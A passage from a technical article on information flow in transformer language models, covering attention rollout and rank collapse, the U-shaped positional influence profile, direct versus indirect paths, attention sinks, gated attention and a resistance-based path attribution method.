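| 1, 1, 1, … | infinite | 61% | 99.8% | >99.9% | 100% |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, … | infinite | 32% | 90% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1/10, 1/10, 1/10, … | infinite | 7% | 30% | 67% | 100% |
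| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | infinite | 27% | 55% | 70% | 100% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 0.64 | 12% | 18% | 19% | 20% |

Residual connections alone therefore do not prevent collapse, which occurs for any constant λ above zero, including the conventional 1/2. Chowdhury's closed-form profile for untrained networks uses a constant λ. Chowdhury finds that the path on which the last token's content stays in the residual stream through every layer has a weight of (1 − λ)^L, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for λ = 1/2 and 28 layers.

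A finite sum is also hard to reach if λ is the length of the attention output relative to the residual stream. When every block adds a vector of about the same length, the stream grows at most in proportion to depth. λ then falls no faster than a constant times the series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose sum is infinite. The sum of λ would be finite only if attention outputs kept shrinking compared with what other blocks have added. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not claim that trained models have this property. A likelier reason these models do not collapse is that the attention steps in a few dozen layers add up to too little.

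Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, keep the total mixing finite by treating the layers as small steps of a continuous process with a fixed duration. In their model, doubling the number of layers halves each step, so extra depth makes the approximation finer without adding mixing.

### Whether the vectors themselves become alike

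Rollout tracks only attention weights. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) instead analyses the token vectors in a continuous model with residual connections and normalisation but no feed-forward blocks. If the value matrix is the identity, all token vectors converge to the first token's starting vector for almost every starting point, regardless of the queries and keys.

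Their simulations rarely reached complete collapse. In one with 200 tokens, the vectors had gathered into seven clusters by depth 150, then hardly moved until at least depth 500. The depth needed for complete collapse can grow exponentially with the square root of the factor that scales the attention scores. Karagodin and colleagues therefore consider the long-lasting clusters more relevant to real networks than the final state.

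With other value matrices, the tokens may never merge. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) gives an example with two tokens in a plane, where the value matrix multiplies one coordinate by 8 and the other by 3. The first token settles at (1, 0) and the second at (−0.8, 0.6), and the second returns there after any small disturbance. About 38 percent of random starting positions ended in a configuration like this. The example disproves a conjecture by Karagodin and colleagues that, with value matrices of this kind, every token ends up pointing in one of two opposite directions that depend only on the value matrix.

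In Yi's example, the second token still gives a third of its attention to the first. With a constant λ, rollout would eventually attribute the second token's entire vector to the first token, although the two vectors remain far apart. By contrast, sensitivity to a small change in either token fades with depth because the configuration is stable, but a large change to the second token's starting vector can make that token settle at a different point.

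### Early and late tokens at finite depth

For networks with a limited number of layers, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove three propositions about the share of the first k tokens in the last token's vector, for any k:

- Adding a layer never reduces it.
- Reducing λ in any layer, which gives the residual stream more weight, never increases it.
- Adding a positional encoding that favours recent tokens never increases it.

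The table shows the first two, one along its rows and the other between its first three rows. All three assume that a later token never gives the first k tokens a larger total share of its attention than an earlier token does. An added top layer lets the walk continue from an earlier position, and under this assumption the walk is at least as likely to end among the first k tokens from there. Uniform attention satisfies the assumption, but a head violates it if one token attends only to itself and the next attends far back. Such violations are rare in attention averaged over many texts. Herasimchyk and colleagues found them in at most one in a million comparisons for ALiBi models and in 0.42 percent for models with rotary encoding.

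These opposing tendencies can, but need not, produce a U-shaped profile, with most influence at the two ends of the text. In one counterexample, 99 percent of token 2's attention goes to itself and 98 percent of token 3's attention goes to token 2. With a total mixing of 2 in the continuous version of the model, token 2 contributes 84 percent of token 3's final vector, even though the attention satisfies the ordering assumption. Huan and Yuan likewise conclude that neither the causal mask nor residual connections alone force a U-shape.

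Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the effect of λ in six trained models by multiplying the output of every attention block by 0.8 or 1.2. Weaker attention should move influence from the first tokens to the last, and stronger attention should do the opposite. All 24 measured changes in the gradient shares of the first 26 and last 26 tokens were in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were usually much smaller than predicted. In Qwen3-8B, for example, weaker attention raised the share of the last 26 tokens by 2.3 percentage points instead of the predicted 7.0. The predictions were calculated with fixed attention weights, whereas in the real model the intervention also changed attention in later layers.

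### What the limits say about real models

We cannot determine from a real model whether the sum of λ is finite or infinite, because any finite list of values could continue either way. After 28 layers, the third and fourth rows of the table have similar sums (2.8 and 3.0) and similar shares for token 1 (67 and 70 percent). At this depth, the amount of mixing so far is more informative than the eventual limit.

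The theorem guarantees an eventual collapse, but the proven rates are of little help in estimating these shares because the bound allows almost any profile in a model of ordinary depth. For a text of n tokens, ε is 1/(n·e^M), where M is the largest possible difference between two scores at the same token. Even with uniform attention, where M is 0, the bound for 256 tokens and 28 layers without residual connections allows token 2 a 90 percent share of the last token, while its actual share is about one in a million. If M is 10, ε is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the bound allows any single token more than 99.8 percent.

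When Herasimchyk and colleagues apply rollout to trained models, they also remove much of the effect of content. For ALiBi models, they set the content-dependent part of the attention scores to zero. For models with rotary encoding, this would also erase the positional signal, so they instead average each layer's attention over many texts, taking the value vectors into account. Multiplying the averaged matrices gives nearly the same profile as averaging the rollouts of individual texts, differing by at most 0.0064 on the same 0-to-1 scale as the earlier comparison of gradients with blanked-out tokens.

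This supports the method as a description of average influence by position. But if a head attends to one relevant word in each text, and that word's position varies, averaging spreads the head's attention thinly over many positions. The comparison also covers only each token's total share, so it doesn't show whether averaging preserves the split between direct and indirect paths.

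## Untrained networks and the point where indirect paths take over

Attention weights in a trained model change with every text, so researchers have to measure how much influence travels along direct and indirect paths. In an untrained model, attention is nearly uniform, and the sum over all paths has an exact formula. Chowdhury derived this formula to explain why language models make poor use of the middle of long texts. It also lets us calculate how far back a token must be before its indirect paths outweigh its direct ones.

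### Why attention starts out uniform

With small random query and key matrices, token i gives a weight of about 1/i to each of the i tokens it can attend to. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that under Xavier and He initialisation, two common ways of choosing the random numbers, attention becomes closer to uniform as the query and key vectors get longer.

Larger initial weights can make each token attend to only a few others. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, found that the transition from nearly uniform attention to this state is sharp in very long texts. For unrelated token vectors of standard size, it occurs when the standard deviation of the attention scores reaches √(2 ln n), which is about 3.9 for n = 2,048 tokens. Their networks had no causal mask. The ones that trained well combined small query and key weights with strong residual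 connections, which corresponds to uniform attention with a small λ.

Rotary encoding preserves the uniformity. A random vector with no preferred direction has the same distribution after any rotation, so the scores have the same distribution at every distance. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved the weaker result that the expected score of random queries and keys is zero at every distance.

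Chowdhury calls this symmetry exact, but it holds only across many random draws of the matrices. Within a single network, all tokens share the same matrices. If the token vectors also have a large common component, the scores can vary systematically with distance, although they remain small. The argument does not apply to ALiBi, whose distance penalty does not depend on the queries and keys, so an untrained ALiBi model gives more attention to nearby tokens.

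### The exact sum over paths

Let M be the matrix of uniform causal attention, with entries 1/i in row i up to the diagonal and zeros after it. Without residual connections, the share of source s in the last of n tokens after L layers is the entry

(M^L)_ns = C(n − 1, s − 1) · Σ (−1)^(m−s) C(n − s, m − s) / m^L, with the sum over m from s to n

For three tokens and two layers, this gives token 1 a share of 1 − 2/4 + 1/9 = 11/18, which matches the random walk described earlier.

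For long texts, a simpler formula uses the relative position x = s/n, which runs from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. A step of the random walk from any position is equally likely to end anywhere before it, so it multiplies the position by a random number between 0 and 1. After L steps, x is a product of L such numbers, and its probability density is

(ln 1/x)^(L−1) / (L − 1)!

Chowdhury obtains the same density by repeated integration. A density of 1 corresponds to the average share, 1/n. With one layer, the density is 1 everywhere. With two, it is 0.1 at x = 0.9, 0.7 at x = 0.5 and 4.6 at x = 0.01. Each further step halves the walk's position on average, so the walk collapses onto the first token, as Wu and colleagues proved for more general attention.

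With residual connections, the number of attention steps k follows a binomial distribution with probability λ per layer, and the density becomes

(1 − λ)^L · δ(1 − x) + Σ C(L, k) λ^k (1 − λ)^(L−k) · (ln 1/x)^(k−1) / (k − 1)!, with the sum over k from 1 to L

(Chowdhury writes H for the number of layers, L for the number of tokens and α for λ.) The first term is a spike at the last token, because that token's content can stay in the residual stream through every layer. The term for k = 1 is the same at every position, because a single uniform step is equally likely to reach any token. The terms for larger k rise toward the beginning of the text, because earlier tokens have more tokens after them that can act as relays. This rise is small for tokens in the middle, and the spike does not reach them.

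With 24 layers, λ = 0.1 and 2,048 tokens, the last token keeps 8 percent of the total weight and the first token gets 2.4 percent. The middle token gets 0.023 percent and the second-to-last gets the least, 0.010 percent, compared with an average of 0.049 percent. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove, for a continuous version of the model, that the weight falls all the way from the first token to the second-to-last and rises only at the last. In trained models, they instead find a broad U, where a whole group of recent tokens has high influence.

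### Where the crossover lies

Chowdhury does not separate direct from indirect paths, but the published formula makes this easy. In a long text, the k = 1 term contains the direct paths, and each term with a larger k contains the paths through k − 1 relay tokens. In a short text, the separation is less exact because a token can attend to itself, so a direct path can take more than one attention step. In the three-token example with λ = 1/2, direct paths total 20/72, of which one-step paths contribute only 12/72. In a text of thousands of tokens, self-attention is too weak to matter except at the first few positions.

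The two-step term divided by the one-step term is

((L − 1)/2) · (λ/(1 − λ)) · ln(1/x)

Indirect paths therefore contribute more relative to direct ones when the model has more layers, attention is stronger or the source token is earlier. The next table shows shares as multiples of the average share, with all indirect terms included, for L = 24 and λ = 0.1.

| Position x of the source | Direct | Indirect | Indirect ÷ direct |
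|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 7.2 | 34 |

Direct and indirect paths carry equal weight from a source 54 percent of the way through the text (x = 0.54), and indirect paths carry more from any earlier source. Across all sources, 8 percent of the last token's final vector is its own content, 21 percent arrives directly from other tokens and 71 percent arrives indirectly. For the first of 2,048 tokens, an exact calculation, which has to include self-attention, gives indirect paths about 52 times the weight of direct ones.

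The crossover moves with depth and λ. The entries below give the part of the text, counted from the beginning, in which indirect paths dominate:

| Layers | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | first 7% | first 27% | first 56% | first 87% |
| 24 | first 28% | first 54% | first 76% | first 93% |
| 48 | first 53% | first 74% | first 88% | first 97% |

Doubling the depth has almost the same effect as doubling λ. For the three combinations with Lλ = 2.4, the crossover is at 56, 54 and 53 percent. As in the collapse theorem, the expected number of attention steps matters more than the number of layers. If λ differs between layers, the formula still works, but the probabilities of k steps come from tossing one coin per layer, each with its own bias.

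For λ = 1/2, the conventional value in attention rollout, indirect paths dominate nearly everywhere, even in a network of 12 layers.

### Why sensitivity gives a later source less indirect influence

These ratios compare path weights, and the corresponding ratios for sensitivity are smaller. Chowdhury replaces each layer's value and output matrices with a single number, so all paths add up in full. But in an untrained network, each layer has its own random matrices. A contribution that moves between tokens in layers 3 and 17 passes through different matrices from one that moves in layers 5 and 9, so the two usually point in unrelated directions. When such vectors are added, the squared length of the result is, on average, the sum of their squared lengths. Only paths that use the same layers and differ in their relay tokens still add up in full.

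This affects indirect paths more than direct ones, because there are many more ways to choose two or three layers than one. If attention scales a typical vector by λ/(1 − λ) relative to the residual stream, the ratio of the two-step to the one-step contribution becomes

√((L − 1)/2) · (λ/(1 − λ)) · ln(1/x)

For L = 24 and λ = 0.1, the indirect contributions then total 0.26 times the direct one at x = 0.5, instead of 1.2 times. At x = 0.01 they total 2.2 times the direct one, instead of 34 times. The crossover moves from x = 0.54 to x = 0.08, so indirect paths still dominate for the earliest tokens, but over a much smaller part of the text. This calculation also leaves out the feed-forward blocks and normalisation.

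### Measurements on untrained models

Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, using random weights and texts of 2,048 tokens. For each text, a single backward pass computed the gradient of the sum of all next-token scores with respect to every input embedding. Chowdhury used the length of this gradient at each position to measure influence. The measured and predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.99. The Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far influence would have to move along the text to turn one profile into the other, was 0.02.

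The rank correlation confirms that influence falls from the beginning of the text almost to the end, but it is weak evidence about path weights, because the formula ranks all tokens except the last in the same order for any λ between 0 and 1. The version in which squared lengths add up gives this order too. The Wasserstein distance does depend on λ, but Chowdhury treats λ as a fitted parameter and gives no value for it. The experiment therefore does not locate the crossover in this network.

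The formula matches the sizes of the peaks less well. Chowdhury reports that the highest influence in the untrained network was about 100 times the lowest. With the same λ in every layer, the formula gives a ratio of at least 600 for this depth and length, because a smaller λ raises the spike at the last token and a larger λ raises the peak at the first. Differences in λ between layers could account for part of the gap.

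The test is also limited because it uses the gradient of the sum of the next-token scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the sum measures a change that doesn't affect the prediction. In a random network, the sum is probably as good a probe as any other combination of scores, but in a trained model it may miss influence that does affect the prediction.

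Removing rotary encoding hardly changed the profile (rank correlation 0.99). The profiles of untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers had the same general shape, although these models add position vectors to the embeddings instead of rotating queries and keys. Chowdhury also joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents, and the untrained profile showed no trace of the boundaries between them, as expected if attention barely responds to content.

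In another experiment, Chowdhury trained a Qwen2-0.5B from scratch for 100 steps, using one 2,048-token window per step. Within about 50 steps, sharp peaks appeared at particular positions, while the overall U-shape remained. Chowdhury concludes that training falls back on the shape set by the architecture. But the model had seen only about 200,000 tokens from 50 documents, far too few to show what full training would do. Uniform attention works best as a baseline for measuring what a model has learned.

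### Does the formula explain the weak middle?

Chowdhury describes the middle of the text as a "factorial dead zone" of order 1/(L − 1)!, which is about 4 × 10⁻²³ for 24 layers, but that factor comes from the formula without residual connections. With them, the one-step term gives every token at least Lλ(1 − λ)^(L−1) times the average share, which is 21 percent of the average for 24 layers and λ = 0.1. Even with λ = 1/2, a token in the middle gets about 10⁻⁴ of the average, far more than the factorial factor. The measured ratio of about 100 between peak and trough also rules out a trough as deep as 1/(L − 1)!.

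The spike at the last token has weight (1 − λ)^L, which shrinks with every layer, though Chowdhury treats the spike's size as independent of depth. In a 24-layer network with λ = 1/2, the last token still gets about 85 times as much weight as its neighbour, but far less than the average token in a text of 2,048 tokens.

Chowdhury argues that changing positional encodings does not address the cause of the U-shape, because the shape exists even without positional encodings. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that rotary encoding has almost no effect before training. The symmetry argument no longer applies once a model has learned queries and keys that are not random. Chowdhury acknowledges that the gradient norm does not directly measure how well a model retrieves information, and that training may overcome the initial shape.

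### Does it explain attention sinks?

The least convincing claim is that the rise toward the first token is the "true origin" of attention sinks. A sink is a token that receives a large attention weight within a layer. In Chowdhury's model, the last of 2,048 tokens gives the first token 1/2,048 of its attention in every layer, the same as it gives every other token, so the model has no sinks. The first token's large share comes from adding up paths over many layers.

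Sinks also appear only after some training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) counted the heads whose attention to the first token was at least 30 times a uniform baseline. Of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B, none met this criterion after step 1 or step 512. By step 3,000, about 2 percent of the way through training, 14 did, all in the middle and later layers. By the end of training, 74 did. The first two layers had no such heads at any checkpoint in any of the three models Xu examined, although the causal mask is the same in every layer.

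Other studies trace sinks to particular parts of trained networks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token and the length of that token's vector both jump at around layer 2. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies three interacting causes: a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's processing of the position vectors, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. Models without one or another of these components still develop sinks, so there is probably no single mechanism. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), networks with Pythia-410M's architecture developed much weaker sinks when a gate controlled the attention output, although the causal mask was unchanged.

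The architecture may still favour the first token in a different way. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) links sinks to a difference in variance that exists before training. The first token's attention output is its own value vector, while later tokens average many value vectors, which partly cancel. Chowdhury's formula cannot represent this difference because it assumes normalisation scales all tokens alike.

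The mask also affects where sinks form. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer attention networks on sequences in which no position was more useful than another, and sinks appeared at the first token. When they changed the mask so that every token could attend to the first K tokens, sinks appeared at all K of those tokens.

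## Sensitivity measured in trained models

Most researchers measure how strongly each token affects a trained model's prediction using gradients, which combine the effects of all paths. The measured profiles resemble those predicted from path weights, but a match in total influence doesn't show how much of it travelled directly. Attention sinks provide more information about this because they weaken indirect paths more than direct ones.

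### Mixing and influence by position

Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the mixing coefficient λ in five models with ALiBi encoding, using 1,000 web texts of 2,048 tokens. For each layer, they divided the norm of the attention output by the sum of the norms of the attention output and the residual stream. In most of the models, λ falls with depth, so attention changes the token vectors proportionally more in the early layers. Because the estimate uses only norms, an attention block that adds the same vector to every token raises λ without moving any information between tokens.

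They then compared rollout with measured influence, the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input embedding. One version of rollout had no residual connections, another used the measured λ but left content out of the attention scores, and a third added the average effect of content. Each cell below gives the rank correlation with measured influence, followed by the Wasserstein distance, which is 0 for identical profiles.

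| Model | Layers | No residual connections | Measured λ | Measured λ and average content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 36 | −0.52; 0.63 | 0.60; 0.19 | 0.90; 0.16 |
| MPT-7B | 32 | −0.43; 0.62 | 0.88; 0.09 | 0.53; 0.10 |
| MPT-30B | 48 | −0.56; 0.61 | 0.62; 0.16 | 0.81; 0.05 |
| BLOOM-7B | 30 | −0.44; 0.63 | 0.83; 0.04 | 0.50; 0.18 |
| BLOOM-176B | 70 | −0.57; 0.65 | 0.91; 0.08 | 0.83; 0.01 |

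Without residual connections, rollout collapses onto the first token and partly reverses the ranking of positions. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its average distance was 0.62, compared with 0.09 when λ was adaptive. The conventional λ = 1/2 did about as badly as omitting the residual stream. In a 32-layer model, it implies an average of 16 attention steps, which carry far too much weight to the beginning of the text, so standard rollout exaggerates indirect paths in deep decoders.

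The fit is too loose to answer finer questions, such as whether average content helps. Average content raises the rank correlation for two models and lowers it for three, and for BLOOM-176B it helps by one of the two measures but not by the other.

The early peak could also have a different cause in the trained model than in the rollout. Without content, every ALiBi head gives distant tokens less attention, so the end of a long text gives the beginning very little direct attention, and the rollout's early peak must come mostly from indirect paths. But a trained model can learn to attend directly to the first tokens, which would produce a similar peak.

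The measured profile is an average that mostly reflects texts where the model's next-token predictions are less certain, because the gradient of a probability is small when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token.

### The U-shape after pretraining

Chowdhury compared an untrained and a pretrained Qwen2-0.5B on 200 sequences of 2,048 tokens from a question-answering dataset. Both showed the U-shape, but the ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 100 in the untrained model and about 1,000 in the pretrained one. Training also widened the peak at the end from a single token to the last 10 to 15 percent of the text, and added narrow spikes at particular positions. Pretrained GPT-2 models also showed the U-shape.

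In the texts that Chowdhury made by joining 300-token excerpts, these spikes appeared at the boundaries between documents. The boundaries were at the same positions in every sequence; otherwise, averaging would have flattened the spikes.

The gradient combines direct and indirect paths, so we can't tell from the spikes which route the information takes. The last token may attend directly to the start of a new document, or the tokens that follow the join may take up this information and pass it on.

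Chowdhury argues that the U-shape persists because weak gradients make the model learn more slowly at middle positions. However, all positions share the same weights. A head that learns to find a name near the end of a text uses the same matrices when the name is in the middle, so what it learns in one place can carry over to another. Training also increased the ratio tenfold, which is hard to interpret as the architecture's original profile merely surviving.

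### Comparing attention with sensitivity

Attention contains information about which words matter in a particular text. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, combined the attention each token receives across all heads and later tokens into a measure they called marginal attention. They weighted the attention by the length of the vector that each head writes from that token, so attention to a token with a very short value vector counts for little. They then compared marginal attention with the Jacobian, summed over the same later tokens.

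In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation averaged 0.635 over 85 documents after the general effect of position was removed. It fell to 0.534 with unweighted attention, and to 0.022 when the attention and Jacobian came from different documents.

Maiorca and colleagues explain the match by separating paths with one attention step from paths with several. Marginal attention approximates the contribution of the one-step paths to the Jacobian, so a close match would suggest that the multi-step paths matter less or favour the same tokens.

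Maiorca and colleagues give a reason why the longer paths might matter less. If two heads have random orientations, the second reads only a fraction of what the first wrote. This multiplies their combined effect by about √(d_head/d_model), where d_head is the width of a head and d_model is the width of the residual stream. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 14 heads per layer, the factor is 0.27. But the model's 24 layers form 276 pairs, and training can align heads that work together, so they do not treat this factor as a bound.

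Their experiment with models without attention is a stronger reason for caution. Mamba models carry information forward in a state that they update at every token. The influence profiles of four Mamba models correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with the average attention profile of the transformers, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B in the same test. Words that help to predict the rest of a text will be influential in any good model, whatever route their information takes. The correlation between attention and sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that direct paths carry most of the influence.

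The measured influence of earlier tokens falls roughly as a power of their distance, with an exponent between one half and two thirds. Between a fifth and a third of the influence comes from more than 512 tokens back. It falls more slowly in larger models. The models without attention show the same kind of decline.

In deeper models, attention scores are less useful than gradients for finding which tokens affect a prediction. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained decoder-only transformers on simulated time series, so they knew which past values affected each new one. In one-layer models, attention scores recovered these dependencies fairly accurately. In deeper models, the scores contained little information about them, but a gradient-based method still recovered them.

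These models processed numbers rather than language, but the result is what we would expect if positions in the upper layers hold a blend of many inputs. Maiorca and colleagues averaged over all destinations, which can still show which tokens are important overall.

### How a sink reduces mixing

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even when the head has nothing useful to add. A head can still add very little by attending to a token with a very short value vector. Barbero and colleagues (2025) describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). In their example, BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head changed the residual stream very little unless the previous token was an apostrophe.

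If a head gives a share a of its attention to the sink, its output is

a · v_sink + (1 − a) · (weighted average of the other value vectors)

When v_sink is close to zero and a = 0.8, the contribution of other tokens to the head's output shrinks to a fifth. If all heads did this, a direct path with one attention step would keep 1/5 of its weight, while an indirect path would keep 1/25 with two steps and 1/125 with three.

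This can reverse the balance in the earlier example with 24 layers and λ = 0.1. Suppose every head gives 80 percent of its attention to a sink with a zero value vector and spreads the rest evenly:

| Position x of the source | Indirect ÷ direct, no sink | Indirect ÷ direct, with sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 1.7 |

Indirect paths now outweigh direct ones only for sources in the first 5 percent of the text, down from 54 percent. Real heads don't spread their remaining attention evenly, and a few active heads can still form a strong indirect path, so the example shows only that sinks suppress the diffuse mixing that gives indirect paths their advantage in untrained networks.

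Not every sink produces a near-zero update. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove that if a head concentrates its attention on one token and its output is near zero, that token's value vector must be short. For example, if the sink gets 90 percent of the attention and the output is at most 5 percent as long as the longest value vector, the sink's value vector can be at most 17 percent as long as the longest. In trained vision transformers, they found many sinks with short value vectors, but also sinks with value vectors of normal length, which sent nearly the same update to every token.

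The first token of a decoder attends only to itself, so it cannot collect information from later tokens and distribute it. A sink in a vision transformer can do this for the whole image, because there is no causal mask. If the decoder's first token is always BOS, its value vectors are the same for every text, so attention to it takes weight away from other tokens without bringing in any information about the text, even if those vectors are long.

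*BOS Summary* (2026) removes this restriction by changing the content of BOS while the model reads the prompt, so that BOS carries information about the prompt. Later layers then gave less attention to BOS and more to the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's average score was 3.6 points higher than with the best alternative method, although its attention to BOS fell by only 2 percentage points. Weaker sinks evidently don't have to harm a model, but the improvement may come from the new information in BOS.

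### Do sinks exist to limit mixing?

Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models develop sinks because repeated mixing would otherwise make their token vectors too similar. They used their many-head bound to predict stronger sinks in larger models and tested the prediction on the Llama 3.1 family. Heads that gave the first token more than 80 percent of their attention on average made up 46 percent of the heads in the 8B model, 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. In the largest model, the attention these heads give the first token makes up more than 62 percent of all attention.

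The trend fits the prediction, but larger models may also have more specialised heads that are idle on most texts. A comparison of models with about 120 million parameters is better controlled, because only the length of the training texts varied. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many. Validation loss was similar across the models.

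In the most direct test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and recorded how much the vectors at other positions changed in each layer. When they removed BOS, the change spread much further and attention became more even. On prompts that asked for the sum of a list of numbers, removing BOS also brought the token vectors closer to their average, and this effect grew with prompt length.

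However, removing BOS can impair a model's predictions as well as remove a sink. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with BOS always in first position. When they removed BOS, the share of heads with sinks fell from 91 percent to almost zero, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. That is roughly the difference between choosing among 15 equally likely tokens and choosing among 1,900. If Gemma depends on BOS in the same way, the one-word change may have spread further because the model no longer worked properly.

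Other models depend less on BOS, so removing it does not reliably remove sinks. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), removing BOS from Llama models affects the sink only in the first few layers, and then a new sink forms at the first position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved BOS to position 16 in Llama-2-7B. A strong sink appeared there, but the sink at the first position remained.

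Sinks can also arise in one-layer models, where repeated mixing is impossible. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which the model should do nothing until a trigger appears. A one-layer softmax model can solve this task almost perfectly only if it gives nearly all of its attention to a fixed token wherever there is no trigger. A model with ReLU attention can solve the task without a sink.

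A one-layer model has no indirect paths, so a head's need to do nothing is enough to explain an attention sink. In a deep model, a head that does nothing also passes no information along indirect paths. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes a 2026 proof that sinks act as switches which keep token vectors from becoming too similar. In both explanations, sinks reduce how much information a head moves between tokens. They differ mainly on why training produces sinks.

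Pruning results support the view that many sink heads contribute little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing such heads while keeping the BOS token. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) reports that doing so hardly affected the accuracy of Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. This result fits both explanations, because removing a head also stops it from mixing tokens.

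### Models with gated attention

A learned gate on the attention output gives a head another way to add almost nothing to the model's computation, because the gate's value depends on the current token and can be close to zero. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how Qiu and colleagues tested this in a model with 15 billion parameters. Separate gates for each head reduced attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, while a gate shared by all heads reduced it only to 30.1 percent. When they extended the context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on the long-context benchmark RULER, and the model without gates scored 31.7.

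In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), gates for individual heads or channels eliminated attention sinks, but a single gate per token did not, and neither did gates that ignored the current content. Sinks therefore seem to let each head switch off separately, depending on the text.

These results support the idea that a sink acts as a gate, but they don't show that its purpose is to limit mixing. Weaker sinks also don't imply more mixing, since a gated head can spread its attention over many tokens and still write almost nothing. In gated models, attention weights alone are therefore an even poorer guide to path weights. To test the mixing explanation, one could repeat the one-word change in two otherwise identical models, one with gates and one without. Both would work normally, which avoids the main problem with removing BOS from Gemma.

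When many tokens attend to a sink, their gradients add up at its value vector, so high sensitivity to the first token may partly reflect its role as a sink. If that token is BOS, the sensitivity carries no information about the text, because BOS is the same in every input. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found that gating reduces this accumulation of gradients.

### Small changes and idle heads

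Gradients can miss a model's sensitivity to replacing a token, because an attention sink can make the model insensitive to small changes but still sensitive to a different word. For example, while the apostrophe head in Gemma attends to BOS, a tiny change to the previous token's embedding has almost no effect on it, but replacing that token with an apostrophe switches it on.

Gradients may also reflect sensitivity to changes that no real text could produce. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) proves that a common gradient score gives the largest shift in the output, along a chosen direction, that a very small change of fixed size to a token's embedding could cause. That change need not point toward any other word in the vocabulary, so a token can score high even if replacing it with any real word would have little effect.

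## Replacing tokens to find the routes that matter

Gradients describe the effect of small changes and can miss the effect of replacing a word. Jin and colleagues therefore replaced words in hundreds of prompts and tested which path-based scores predict how much the model's answer changes. A score based on the single strongest path from each token did far better than scores that add up all paths. This suggests that a few strong attention links matter most, but it is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that direct paths outweigh indirect ones.

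### The path of least resistance

Jin and colleagues treat the grid of layers and positions as an electrical network. Each edge is a resistor, and its conductance (how easily current passes) is its weight in attention rollout with λ = 1/2:

c(i, j) = ½ (a(i, j) + δ_ij)

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight averaged over the heads of a layer, and δ_ij is again 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Each edge has resistance 1/c, and resistances in series add, so the resistance of a path is the sum of the resistances of its edges. The score of a source token is 1 divided by the lowest resistance of any path from it to the destination. Jin and colleagues call the method RIFT, for Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers.

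Staying at the same token adds between 1 and 2 to a path's weighted length at each layer. Moving to another token adds 2/a, where a is the attention weight, which is 40 for a weight of 0.05 and 200 for a weight of 0.01. A single low attention weight can therefore make a whole path much longer.

A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the path with the lowest total resistance without listing every path. It starts at the destination after the last layer, where the remaining resistance is zero, and works down one layer at a time. For each position j, it checks every edge to a position i ≥ j that information could reach next. It adds that edge's resistance to the lowest total already found from i onward and keeps the smallest sum. When it reaches the bottom layer, it has the lowest total resistance from every source token to the destination. The number of operations is proportional to L·n²,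 and the whole calculation took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds per prompt.

In the earlier example with three tokens, two layers and λ = 1/2, the path from token 1 that moves to token 3 in layer 2 totals 1 + 6 = 7. The path that moves in layer 1 totals 6 + 1.5 = 7.5, and the path through token 2 totals 4 + 6 = 10. The smallest total is 7, so token 1's score is 1/7.

### Scores that add up all paths

Abnar and Zuidema proposed both rollout, which adds up the weights of all paths, and attention flow, which treats each edge weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the most that can flow from source to destination at once. In their six-layer model without a causal mask, attention flow matched gradients slightly better than rollout (0.61 against 0.54).

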